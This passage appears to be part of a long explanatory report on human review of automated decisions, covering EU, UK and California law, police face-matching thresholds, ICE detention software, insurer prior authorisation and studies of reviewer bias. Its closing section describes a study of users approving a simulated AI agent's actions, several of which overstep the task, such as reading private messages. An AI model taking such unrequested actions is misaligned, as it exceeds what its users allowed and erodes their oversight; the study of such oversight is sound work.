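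The 2026 fine restricts Uber's default, because Uber may not close an account automatically and keep it closed until someone objects. It doesn't seem to restrict the threshold, which is the minimum rating. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human being should have looked at these decisions first. On that reasoning, Uber could keep the same minimum rating if a competent person reviewed each case before the account was deactivated.

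The EU's Platform Work Directive requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. It also requires platforms to regularly evaluate how automated decisions affect workers and, if they find a high risk of discrimination, to change or stop using the system where appropriate. Member states must put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026.

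The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to loosen Article 22 for everyone else. According to PPC Land, the proposal would turn the right into a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions, and would state that they may do so even when a person could have made the decision. This matters most for the contract exception, where a claimant can now argue that automation is unnecessary because staff could do the work. PPC Land still described the text as a proposal in August 2026.

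### The United Kingdom's test of "meaningful" involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) has replaced the UK version of Article 22. The section came fully into force on 5 February 2026. It defines a decision as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so a reviewer who merely confirms the output no longer exempts the decision from the law. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. Holt's score played a large part in her case, which would count against the agency.

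In return, organisations have much more freedom to automate. The old general ban now applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data. An organisation may make other significant decisions without human involvement if it tells those affected, lets them make representations, provides human intervention on request and lets them contest the result. Mills & Reeve cautions in *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) that Uber's process would not necessarily have been legal in the UK, even under these looser rules.

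The Act doesn't define "meaningful". A minister can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations stating which cases do or don't have meaningful human involvement. The regulations could require a minimum reading time, which would affect queues, or treat a very light review as sufficient.

Section 80 also contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if nobody had a chance to approve, refuse or affect the outcome. The difference matters for defaults, such as the 200 refusals that nobody reads at Holt's agency. They are clearly automated under the general test, but an official could argue that they aren't under the intelligence-services test, because a reviewer had 30 days to open the files.

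The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), is consulting on guidance to the new rules on automated decision-making (ADM). Under the draft, *What is ADM?* (2026), the rules apply if a system makes a decision about a person, the decision is significant, and it lacks meaningful human involvement. The ICO advises organisations to consider all three conditions together, because an organisation that misidentifies the decision may look for human involvement at the wrong point.

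One of the ICO's examples is a hospital whose software predicts how urgently incoming patients need care. The ICO counts using those predictions to triage patients without meaningful human involvement as an automated decision, even though a doctor presumably sees each patient later. It is therefore treating the order of a queue as a decision. By the same reasoning, Holt's agency would have to look at how its files are sorted as well as at the reviewer's confirmation, since the sorting determines the 200 claimants whose files no one reads.

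On what counts as "meaningful", the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* explains that the new law clarifies a position already in the ICO's earlier guidance. The 2020 guidance belongs to the "meaningful" group in Green's survey and requires the same authority, competence and full information. The ICO lets employers either add meaningful involvement, which takes a decision outside the rules, or automate the decision with the safeguards.

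Employers may not realise they have made this choice. The ICO spoke to 30 employers about recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded, as quoted in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*, that many who automate hiring are probably making solely automated decisions. A sample of 30 is too small to show how common this is.

The UK rules can therefore apply to a queue or a default when it amounts to a significant decision about someone. But the remedies belong to the person affected. A patient whom the software ranked too low could contest her own place, while these provisions would not require the hospital to get anyone's approval for the ranking rule. The ICO's guidance, which will inform a statutory code of practice, is still a draft.

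### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act approaches the matter from the design of the product. Its Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software for deciding on public benefits, creditworthiness and employment. The company that develops such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor its operation and notice anomalies;
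- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case;
- stop the system safely.

A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They can override an output, but Article 14 requires case-by-case confirmation only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. For those systems, two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. This rule has exceptions, for example in policing and border control.

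Article 14 goes beyond the review of individual decisions by covering monitoring for anomalies, which could mean comparing thousands of outcomes. An overseer who did so might notice that the software flags people with back pay too often. However, the article does not require that the overseer approve the threshold or have the power to change it. It also does not limit how many files a reviewer must get through in an hour, although an overseer with 20 minutes a file and no payroll dates could argue that she lacks the necessary support. Other parts of the Act contain duties to assess risks and impacts.

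None of this binds developers yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force," *The National Law Review*, July 2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as benefits software, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

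### California's SB 947

California's governor signed SB 947, a law on automated decisions about employees, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The legislation tracker GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the final text. The law's main review requirements cover discipline and dismissal, and they depend on how heavily an employer relies on the software:

| Employer's reliance on the software | What the law requires |
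|---|---|
| Sole | The employer may not make the decision this way |
| Primary | A person must corroborate the decision, and the employee must receive a written notice |
| Less than primary | No corroboration or notice |

The law does not define "primarily", so employers have a reason to describe the software as one factor among several. But once someone has shown that an employer used such a system for a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law and can seek damages in court, but the text gives employees no right to sue for damages themselves.

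SB 947 is unusually clear about what happens when review fails. If the employer can't corroborate the output, or the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it to discipline or dismiss anyone. When an employer relies primarily on software, an uncorroborated flag therefore leads to no punishment by default. Holt's agency had the opposite default, so an unread flag became a refusal.

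The law also bans some uses of software, regardless of what a reviewer thinks of the individual case. An employer may not use it to infer an employee's protected status, such as race or religion, or to predict which workers will exercise their legal rights and then act against those workers. These bans apply to the system, but they don't cover the threshold at which software flags a worker or the order in which managers read the flags.

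The review requirement weakened as the bill moved through the legislature. When the state Senate passed its version, its press release *CA Senate Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (California State Senate, 2026) promised "independent verification". The final text lets a reviewer corroborate the output with personnel files or witness interviews, but also with the data that produced it. Suppose the clock at one warehouse entrance runs fast, so the software wrongly counts 12 late shifts for a worker and recommends dismissal. A manager could corroborate that recommendation by counting the 12 late shifts in the same clock records.

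## What happens when a threshold or default changes and the reviewers stay?

Most laws that require human review let the organisation choose its own thresholds and defaults. British police chiefs, the US immigration service and one of the largest US health insurers have all changed how their software treats people while reviewers kept the formal power to decide each case. These cases may show only that a duty to review doesn't stop decisions from moving to the people who configure the software, not that it causes the move.

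### Police searches of custody photographs

British police can search for a face in the Police National Database, an intelligence system that all forces share. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, such as a still from a security camera, and software from the company Cognitec compares it with about 19 million photographs taken of people in custody. The *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, reports around 25,000 searches a month.

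The software lists people whose faces score above a similarity threshold. A trained operator compares the faces by eye and can reject every match. If the operator confirms one, an investigating officer checks it again and must look for other evidence before acting. Neither reviewer sees a correct match that scored below the threshold.

In September 2024 police chiefs learned from tests that their facial recognition software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. Wilding and Boffey report from NPCC documents, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, that the share of searches returning a possible match then fell from 56 to 14 percent. At 25,000 searches a month, that is about 10,500 fewer searches returning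 a possible match. Forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads", and the NPCC reversed the change the following month.

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, ran the tests. Its *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes how it reused photographs of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) from a 2022 Metropolitan Police dataset and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches where that person was in the database. In another 3,914 searches the person was absent, so any match was false. The table gives the results at five thresholds, and its last three columns cover only the searches for absent people.

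| Threshold | Right person found | False match, everyone | False match, Black women | False match, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Press coverage focused on the threshold of 0.80, where false matches were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women. At 0.70 the ratio was only about five to one, but seven in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the database produced a false match, so the ratio alone is a poor guide to harm. A threshold of 0.90 removed every false match in the test but created a different inequality, because the software missed 13 percent of Black subjects and 2 percent of Asian subjects.

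The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use, but the Home Office says the software finds the right person in over 99 percent of searches at the operational setting. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower.

The police have a serious argument for a lower threshold, which is that a higher one hides some true matches. It may hide more in practice than in the laboratory, because security footage is often worse than the volunteers' photographs. Amanda Blakeman, the chief constable who leads on the database, said in a statement carried by DESIblitz that the reversal "was made to best protect the public from those who could cause harm". Under the cost rule, this amounts to treating a missed suspect as much worse than a false match that an officer can discard.

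Whether that is reasonable depends on how many of the lost matches were correct, which the fall from 56 to 14 percent doesn't show. Police could find out by rerunning a sample of past searches at both thresholds and following up the results. If nearly all the extra matches were false, the lower threshold would mostly create work for operators and put people in the database at risk of becoming suspects in crimes they had nothing to do with.

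Defending the system, a Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that "there is human involvement in every step of the process." The ministry also says these checks predate the tests, which means operators were checking faces at both thresholds, so their presence can't show which threshold was better. Their review matters only if they reliably reject false matches, including for the groups that get the most of them. The National Physical Laboratory did not include their work in its evaluation.

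By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though nobody knows how many people police had questioned because of a false match. The association of elected police commissioners (APCC, 2025) said the lack of known harm was "more by luck than design" and complained that nobody had told the affected communities about the bias. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) from the Information Commissioner's Office, the data-protection regulator, deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said her office had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office. Neither body could object when the NPCC lowered the threshold again.

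The software version mattered as well as the threshold. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the database runs a 2020 version of the software, which Cognitec has updated several times since.

The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm. As of December 2025, it planned to test the algorithm in operation in early 2026 and expected police to start using it that year, but these plans don't establish that police have switched. It had also asked the police inspectorate to examine the searches, and expected that work to begin by the end of March 2026. According to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*, the laboratory tested an Idemia algorithm intended for a new national matching service, and it made no errors for any group across a wide range of thresholds.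 With photographs of that quality, officials would no longer have to trade missed cases against false matches, but they might still have to with blurred footage.

Someone will still have to set the new threshold. *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* (Biometric Update, May 2026) describes how police forces choose their own thresholds for live facial recognition, which scans passers-by. South Wales Police uses 0.64 and requires a "full rationale" from anyone who wants to set a lower one.

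### Immigration detention in New York

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests people the government wants to deport. The law lets ICE choose whether to detain or release many of them, and ICE may ask for a bond, which is money meant to ensure that the person attends later hearings. To make this choice, ICE officers use a risk-assessment tool that recommends an outcome. They could override the recommendation and release anyone who convinced them that he or she was not dangerous and would attend the hearings. A detainee could later ask an immigration judge for release. Lawyers for the detainees said that this took weeks or months, and that judges then granted bond to about 40 percent.

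The tool originally had four outcomes: release without bond, release on bond, referral to a supervisor, and detention without bond. According to the complaint in *Velesaca v. Wolf*, which Judge Hellerstein summarised in his federal court opinion of 4 May 2020, ICE removed the bond option in 2015 and the release option in mid-2017. After that, the tool could only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor. David Hausman, a political scientist who analysed ICE's records for the plaintiffs, found them consistent with both changes.

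ICE changed the tool nationwide without publishing how the tool worked. Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, were the first outsiders to obtain the algorithm and describe its method. The plaintiffs also alleged that ICE's New York office had separately adopted an unannounced "No-Release Policy" at about the same time.

Hausman compared ICE's final decisions in New York before and after 6 June 2017. "Low-risk" here means the tool rated the person as a low danger and unlikely to flee.

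| | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone: released without bond | 16% | Under 2% |
| Everyone: bond set | 13% | Under 0.1% |
| Low-risk: released without bond | 348 of 874 (40%) | 9 of 322 (3%) |
| Low-risk: bond set | 61 of 874 (7%) | 3 of 322 (1%) |
| Low-risk: detained without bond | 465 of 874 (53%) | 310 of 322 (96%) |

ICE denied that the policy existed. A deputy director of the New York office declared that officers still considered each person individually. He attributed the high detention rate to a national rise in missed hearings and to the kind of people officers arrested. In the 2019 fiscal year, 2,108 of the 2,477 people they arrested had a conviction or a pending criminal charge.

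This could account for part of the overall change, but it is a weak explanation for the low-risk group, whose danger and risk of flight the tool had already assessed. It is weaker still if the plaintiffs are right that the 2017 revision also made the tool classify significantly more people as risks, as the New York Civil Liberties Union, NYCLU (2020), said in a December 2020 motion. Anyone still rated low-risk should then have been, if anything, safer to release than before.

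Judge Alvin Hellerstein ordered the New York office on 31 March 2020 not to apply any practice stricter than those in use before 6 June 2017. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker* recounts that in his later opinion, a preliminary ruling, he found a "clear and substantial likelihood" that the plaintiffs could prove the policy existed. In their December motion, the plaintiffs said that ICE was still using the altered tool and that its own witness couldn't name any substantive policy it had changed to comply. ICE opposed the motion, and the parties entered settlement talks in 2021.

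Detention was still, or once again, almost universal later. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025) describes a filing in which the detainees' lawyers said the New York office released one person and offered nobody bond between January 2024 and February 2025.

The table alone can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the office's policy, because both changed at about the same time. NYCLU (2020) told the court in March of that year that New York supervisors would "almost inevitably" order detention when the tool referred a case to them. If so, restoring the release option might have changed little. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* also blames the officers, arguing that they manipulated the tool by detaining low-risk people across the board. Because ICE altered the tool nationwide, figures from other cities would help. If offices elsewhere kept releasing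 low-risk people after June 2017, the New York policy would explain most of the fall. If releases collapsed everywhere at once, the tool would be a more likely cause, although a national order to detain more people could have produced the same pattern.

### Care after hospital

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. More than half of those eligible have chosen Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays a private insurer a fixed amount per member. The insurer can require prior authorisation, which means it must approve certain care in advance. A patient leaving hospital after a stroke may need this approval for a place in a nursing or rehabilitation facility.

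The three largest insurers in the programme, including UnitedHealthcare, told Senate investigators that only a human reviewer could make a final denial. A nurse or doctor could therefore approve a request whatever the software indicated, and a patient could appeal against a denial.

UnitedHealthcare was automating the process in which these reviewers worked. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a model that an internal company committee considered in early 2021. In tests, requests were handled faster and more were denied. According to the minutes, denials rose because the original reviewers had missed evidence against the requests. The committee tentatively approved the model a month later. In April 2021 it also approved "Machine Assisted Prior Authorization", after hearing that it cut the average review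 by six to ten minutes. A doctor or nurse still had to verify the evidence.

UnitedHealthcare also passed work to naviHealth, a company its parent had acquired. A January 2022 presentation shows a naviHealth coordinator using an algorithm, nH Predict, to determine the best place for a patient's further care while the patient is still in hospital. Managers reportedly required naviHealth staff to keep stays close to the length the algorithm predicted. If they did, the prediction worked as a default, because a coordinator who wanted to allow a patient more days had to justify them. The Senate report's summary of findings doesn't mention such a target, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the rest of the case. In a July 2026 letter to UnitedHealthcare, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote only that insurers' employees "may have been pressured" to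 follow machine-generated recommendations.

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 16.3 percent in 2021 and 22.7 percent in 2022. Its denial rate for nursing facilities alone was nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019, and more than doubled in the two years after its parent company bought naviHealth. That rate was 12.6 percent in 2022 and had not fallen by June 2024, when federal inspectors found it was 12.9 percent.

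According to the inspectors' findings in the senators' letter, UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7 percent of the nursing-facility denials that patients or their doctors appealed. In nearly every appealed case, the first reviewer had refused care that the company later accepted it should cover. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the figure doesn't mean that nearly all denials were wrong. Nor does a rise in denials necessarily mean that decisions got worse, and the company's committee may have been right that reviewers had been missing evidence.

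Evidence from the other two insurers makes it harder to blame software for the rise. CVS introduced artificial intelligence to cut its spending on nursing facilities, yet its denial rate for post-hospital care stayed fairly stable. The number of requests for such care that it put through prior authorisation grew by 57.5 percent, while its membership grew by about 40 percent. CVS had changed which cases went to a reviewer. It also shelved a plan to require fewer authorisations because the lost savings were "too large to move forward".

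Between 2020 and 2022, Humana's rate of denials rose by 54 percent for long-term acute care hospitals, which cost more than any other kind of care after a hospital stay. Investigators could not establish how much Humana used predictive software for denials, but they found that a senior medical director had stressed the cost of these hospitals to reviewers in training sessions. Managers can evidently change outcomes across many cases by instructing reviewers, without changing a threshold.

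### Does a duty to review push decisions upstream?

In all three cases, people with authority over the system changed it while others kept reviewing individual cases. Review didn't prevent the changes, but these examples can't establish that it caused them, because none includes a time or place without a duty to review for comparison. British operators were checking faces before and after September 2024, the law required ICE to consider people individually throughout, and all three insurers said they reserved final denials for humans.

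The cases are also unrepresentative. They became public through leaks, lawsuits and a Senate inquiry because somebody objected to decisions made above the reviewers' level. An agency whose staff talked managers out of a bad threshold would be unlikely to come to public attention in these ways.

Still, each case suggests how review could move decisions into the thresholds and defaults. In the clearest case, New York, ICE acknowledged in court that a blanket refusal to release people would conflict with immigration law, at least without a public rule-making process. An office that wanted such a policy therefore had a reason to keep it unannounced and go on issuing what looked like individual decisions. The duty to decide each case could have led the office to hide the policy, though it wouldn't have created the wish to detain everyone. This explanation assumes a motive that ICE denies.

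In the police case, chiefs may have tolerated more false matches because they expected officers to catch them. But the NPCC documents that Wilding and Boffey quote cite the loss of leads instead, and the Home Office cited human involvement more than a year later. Minutes from October 2024 showing that chiefs relied on the visual checks would be much better evidence for this explanation.

The likely mechanism at UnitedHealthcare is the expense of paying a nurse or doctor to examine every request, which gives the company an incentive to let software prepare more of the decision. But denials also save money, so the company would have had a reason to automate them even if no human had to take part.

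Adding reviewers could lead officials to set a lower threshold or a harsher default than they otherwise would, or to examine their choice less carefully, because they expect someone to correct the results. The claim that review pushes decisions upstream should be read in this sense, since review can't increase the share of cases that thresholds and defaults settle. In an agency with no reviewers, they already settle every case.

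Researchers could test this when a new law requires some agencies, but not other similar ones, to review each decision. They would run the same old cases through every agency's software, using the settings from before and after the law, and count how many cases each version flagged or refused by default. Using the same cases would rule out ICE's explanation that the people being assessed had changed.

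Suppose agencies under the new duty flag 10 percent of the test cases before the law and 16 percent afterwards, while agencies without the duty go from 10 to 14 percent. Four of the six points would probably have happened without the duty, which might explain the other two. If both groups rose by six points, the duty would have made no difference to the settings, and one could say only that it didn't prevent the change. If the rate rose only at agencies under the duty, that would support the stronger claim that the duty led to the change. The researchers would also need to record the outcomes after review, since reviewers might undo part of the change.

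Two recent laws come close to providing such a test. If some EU countries are late in adopting the Platform Work Directive, a company will need a human decision to remove a driver in one country but perhaps not in another, and researchers could compare its minimum ratings in the two. However, the directive also requires evaluations, which could affect the thresholds independently. SB 947 will apply in California from July 2027, and researchers could then compare employers' warehouses there with the same employers' warehouses in other states. Neither comparison would reveal the effect if a company used one setting everywhere. Researchers would also have to persuade companies to disclose their thresholds, and the Home Office and the NPCC refused to disclose theirs.

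## How well do individual reviewers catch errors?

The Home Office relies on police operators to reject false matches, but the National Physical Laboratory tested only the software. Researchers have studied reviewers in hiring, child protection, bail hearings and college admissions, and their results conflict. Some reviewers copied a biased recommendation almost exactly, while others were less likely to follow scores that a software fault had made wrong. Few of these studies could check whether a reviewer's decision was right, so most measure something narrower than accuracy.

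### How often reviewers override, and how well

An override rate measures how often reviewers depart from the software, but not whether they were right to. Suppose Dana Holt's agency gives two reviewers 100 flagged claims each, and 40 of each reviewer's flags are wrongful. The first reviewer overrides 30 flags at random. On average she clears 12 wrongful flags and 18 correct ones, which leaves 28 wrongful flags and creates 18 missed cases. That makes 46 errors, compared with 40 if she had overridden nothing. The second reviewer overrides 10 flags, nine of them wrongful, which leaves 32 errors. A manager who looked only at override rates might think the first reviewer was more independent.

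A low override rate doesn't prove automation bias, since a perfect reviewer would rarely override very accurate software. To show automation bias, a researcher needs cases where the software is wrong and the reviewer could have known. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two forms. In an omission error, the reviewer overlooks a problem because the software didn't flag it. In a commission error, the reviewer acts on a wrong recommendation despite information that contradicts it. People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, by ignoring software after seeing it fail, even if it still predicts better than they do.

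The task may affect which mistake is more likely. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, much of the research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, such as a pilot working out what is wrong with an aircraft, where a correct answer exists and a person could in principle find it. Research on algorithm aversion mostly concerns forecasts of what people will do, where everyone is often wrong. Holt's claim is closer to a diagnosis because her payslips would have settled it, while bail and child-protection scores are forecasts.

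### Biased advice in hiring

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that tested whether professionals would correct discriminatory advice. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany spent five minutes adding up numbers and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The researchers then trained models to predict these results from personal details. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

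Next, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals each looked at 12 pairs of these people and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. About a third got advice from a fair model, a third from a generic model, and a third got no advice. The researchers told those who got advice which kind of model it came from, and warned that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

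The professionals followed the generic model as often as the fair one. A public summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), leads with this result and concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. It doesn't mention how little the professionals followed either model. Even when the model graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, which is close to chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

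The advice still changed the overall pattern of choices. Professionals without advice tended to favour women over otherwise similar men. That preference disappeared among those with a fair model, and those with a generic model favoured men. A slight effect on each decision, which a person looking at a single choice could hardly have noticed, was enough to reverse the direction of discrimination.

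Human judgment had little chance to help in this experiment. The professionals saw only the characteristics that the generic model used, and they couldn't interview anyone. Their pay also gave them a reason to follow the generic model, which was somewhat more accurate than the fair one in the researchers' checks. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of them, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

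Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found that people imitated biased advice much more closely. They analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 people recruited online. For each decision, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the résumés were matched for quality, two from white candidates and two from candidates of one other racial group. The fifth candidate was unqualified. The researchers simulated the software's recommendations to control how strongly it favoured one group. The table gives their estimates for well-paid, high-status jobs.

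| Software's recommendations | Chance that a participant chose more white candidates than others |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Both groups equally | 49% |
| White candidates 74% of the time | 75% |
| White candidates only | 90% |
| White candidates 26% of the time | 25% |
| No white candidates | 9% |

Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor moved their choices towards them. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations before choosing seemed to make some participants' choices less stereotyped, but no individual comparison was statistically significant.

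This is strong evidence that reviewers can pass along a bias, but weaker evidence that they accept obvious errors. Because the four main candidates were equally good, participants never had to choose a worse candidate to follow the software. The software never recommended the unqualified candidate, and the researchers excluded decisions in which a participant chose that person. The recommendation worked as a tie-breaker, and a recruiter who saw a clearly better applicant might have resisted it. Each participant also made only three decisions with advice, so they had little chance to notice a pattern.

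### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County created a test that would have been unethical to set up on purpose. After the county introduced its screening tool in August 2016, database queries sometimes returned zeros for facts the county had on record, so staff saw some wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues took a sample of 11,802 reports that staff could choose whether to investigate, recalculated the scores, and compared them with those shown on the screen.

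Staff dealt best with scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of the reports that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the rest. The outcomes support these choices. Among the families investigated in this range, more than half of those whose score was too low went on to receive services, compared with 15 percent of the others.

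Staff seem to have been worse at catching scores that were too high. They overrode the tool by not investigating 43 percent of the reports it had mistakenly marked for automatic investigation, compared with 34 percent of all marked reports. They could therefore tell the difference to some extent. But if a fifth of the marks were mistaken, staff would have overridden about 32 percent of the correct ones, and most of their overrides would have been of correct marks. Among reports scored below the highest band, they investigated overestimated cases about as often as correctly scored ones.

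Overriding a correctly calculated score isn't necessarily an error, because the score is only a prediction and staff also consider what the caller says. Many of the wrong scores were close to the right ones. Staff may not have realised that any score was wrong. Judging the call and the records as they did before the tool arrived would have led them to depart more often from the faulty scores anyway.

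Two other studies of the hotline look at racial disparities. Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared staff decisions with those the tool would have made alone. According to the summary in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026), staff narrowed the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children from 20 to 9 percent. Rittenhouse and colleagues call that comparison "purely theoretical", because the county never meant to use the tool without people. In the April 2024 version of their own before-and-after study, the racial gap fell by 31 percent overall and by 48 percent among reports with the same score, both larger falls than in the 2023 version. The year-by-year estimates suggest that the overall gap narrowed sharply in 2016 and then widened again, although the reduction among the highest-scoring reports lasted.

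The two studies address different questions and could both be right, since staff with the tool might produce a smaller gap than either staff or the tool would alone. But they differ on the value of discretion. Cheng and colleagues credit staff with reducing the disparities in the scores. Rittenhouse and colleagues found the largest improvement among reports scoring 18 or more, where the default makes it harder for staff to close a case. The gap in that group fell by six percentage points, or 65 percent. Differences between individual screeners also narrowed, which suggests that the tool restrained those whose decisions had been most unequal.

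A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors, since staff could remove the gap entirely by tossing a coin for every report. Rittenhouse and colleagues try to address this by counting wrongful flags and missed cases, using later removals from home as the measure of need. They report that both kinds of error fell for Black and white children. But removals depend partly on the county's own decisions, a weakness the ACLU's auditors pointed out.

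### Judges and admissions officers

Bail judges provide a better test of accuracy, because researchers can check whether a released defendant misses court or is arrested again. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States where judges saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain. The law there lets judges consider only the risk of those two outcomes, which the authors call misconduct.

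A judge can override the recommendation for two reasons. She may think the software has misjudged this defendant, or she may want to release more or fewer people in general, which amounts to preferring a different threshold. To isolate the first reason, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the software at the judge's own release rate. The effect of a judge's discretion is

misconduct rate among the people the judge released − misconduct rate among the people the software would have released, if it released the same share

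In a hypothetical example, a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss court or are arrested again, a rate of 20 percent. If only 14 of the 80 defendants the software rated lowest-risk would have done so, or 17.5 percent, the judge's discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.5 percentage points. A judge who wanted a different release rate but ranked defendants exactly as the software did would score zero on this measure.

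The software would have released some people whom the judge detained, and nobody knows what those people would have done if released. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore use the behavior of defendants released by lenient judges to estimate how those detained by strict judges would have behaved.

One study found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the software when they overrode it, while the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. On average, discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent.

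The skilled and less skilled judges overrode at similar rates, at similar levels of risk and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court could not have told them apart by monitoring override rates. The difference in skill seems to come from how they used other information. The less skilled judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, the skilled judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less skilled judges put more on demographic factors such as race.

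These results come from one city, and they depend on the estimates for people whom judges detained. They also rest on the assumption that judges pursue only the aim the law allows. A judge who released a father so that he could look after his children might look unskilled by this measure. The researchers tried several definitions of misconduct and looked separately at groups of defendants, and got similar results.

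High override rates can be a warning sign in other fields. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, which found that managers who often overrode a hiring algorithm made worse hires.

College admissions has no comparable outcome, since a university has many aims and no single correct list of students. Lee and colleagues asked more narrowly whether officers' decisions depended on the particular score they saw. They built two models of about equal accuracy for a selective American university and randomly chose which model's score to display for each of 19,545 applications in the 2022 cycle. The models put 73 percent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, so many applicants got a better or worse score by chance.

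Showing officers the higher score raised those applicants' chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues conclude that arbitrary differences between models had little effect on decisions. However, the margin of error allows for an effect of about one percentage point. The university admitted only about 4 percent of these applicants when officers saw the lower score, so an effect of that size would improve an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter.

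The experiment also doesn't show that officers caught errors, because an officer who never looked at the score would be as unaffected by it as one who weighed it carefully and rejected it. The university also gave the score a modest role. Officers could use it to decide which applications to read first, but the university set no threshold for advancing or rejecting applicants.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

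People now do a different kind of individual review when they supervise AI agents, programs that carry out a series of tasks such as sending emails and booking travel. Many agents pause for the user's approval before taking an action, so a user may make dozens of small decisions in a session.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent through one day. The agent attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages. Participants who decided on each action individually blocked 60 percent of the unnecessary actions and allowed 94 percent of the necessary ones. They spent an average of about eight seconds on each action.

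These reviewers did fairly well, and the 60 percent figure may understate how well. Most participants allowed the agent to phone the airport to confirm a flight. This counted as an error in the experiment, but many users might welcome it. Excluding that action, participants blocked 68 percent. But nothing real was at stake, and unnecessary actions made up more than a third of the total. People may be less alert when such actions are rare.

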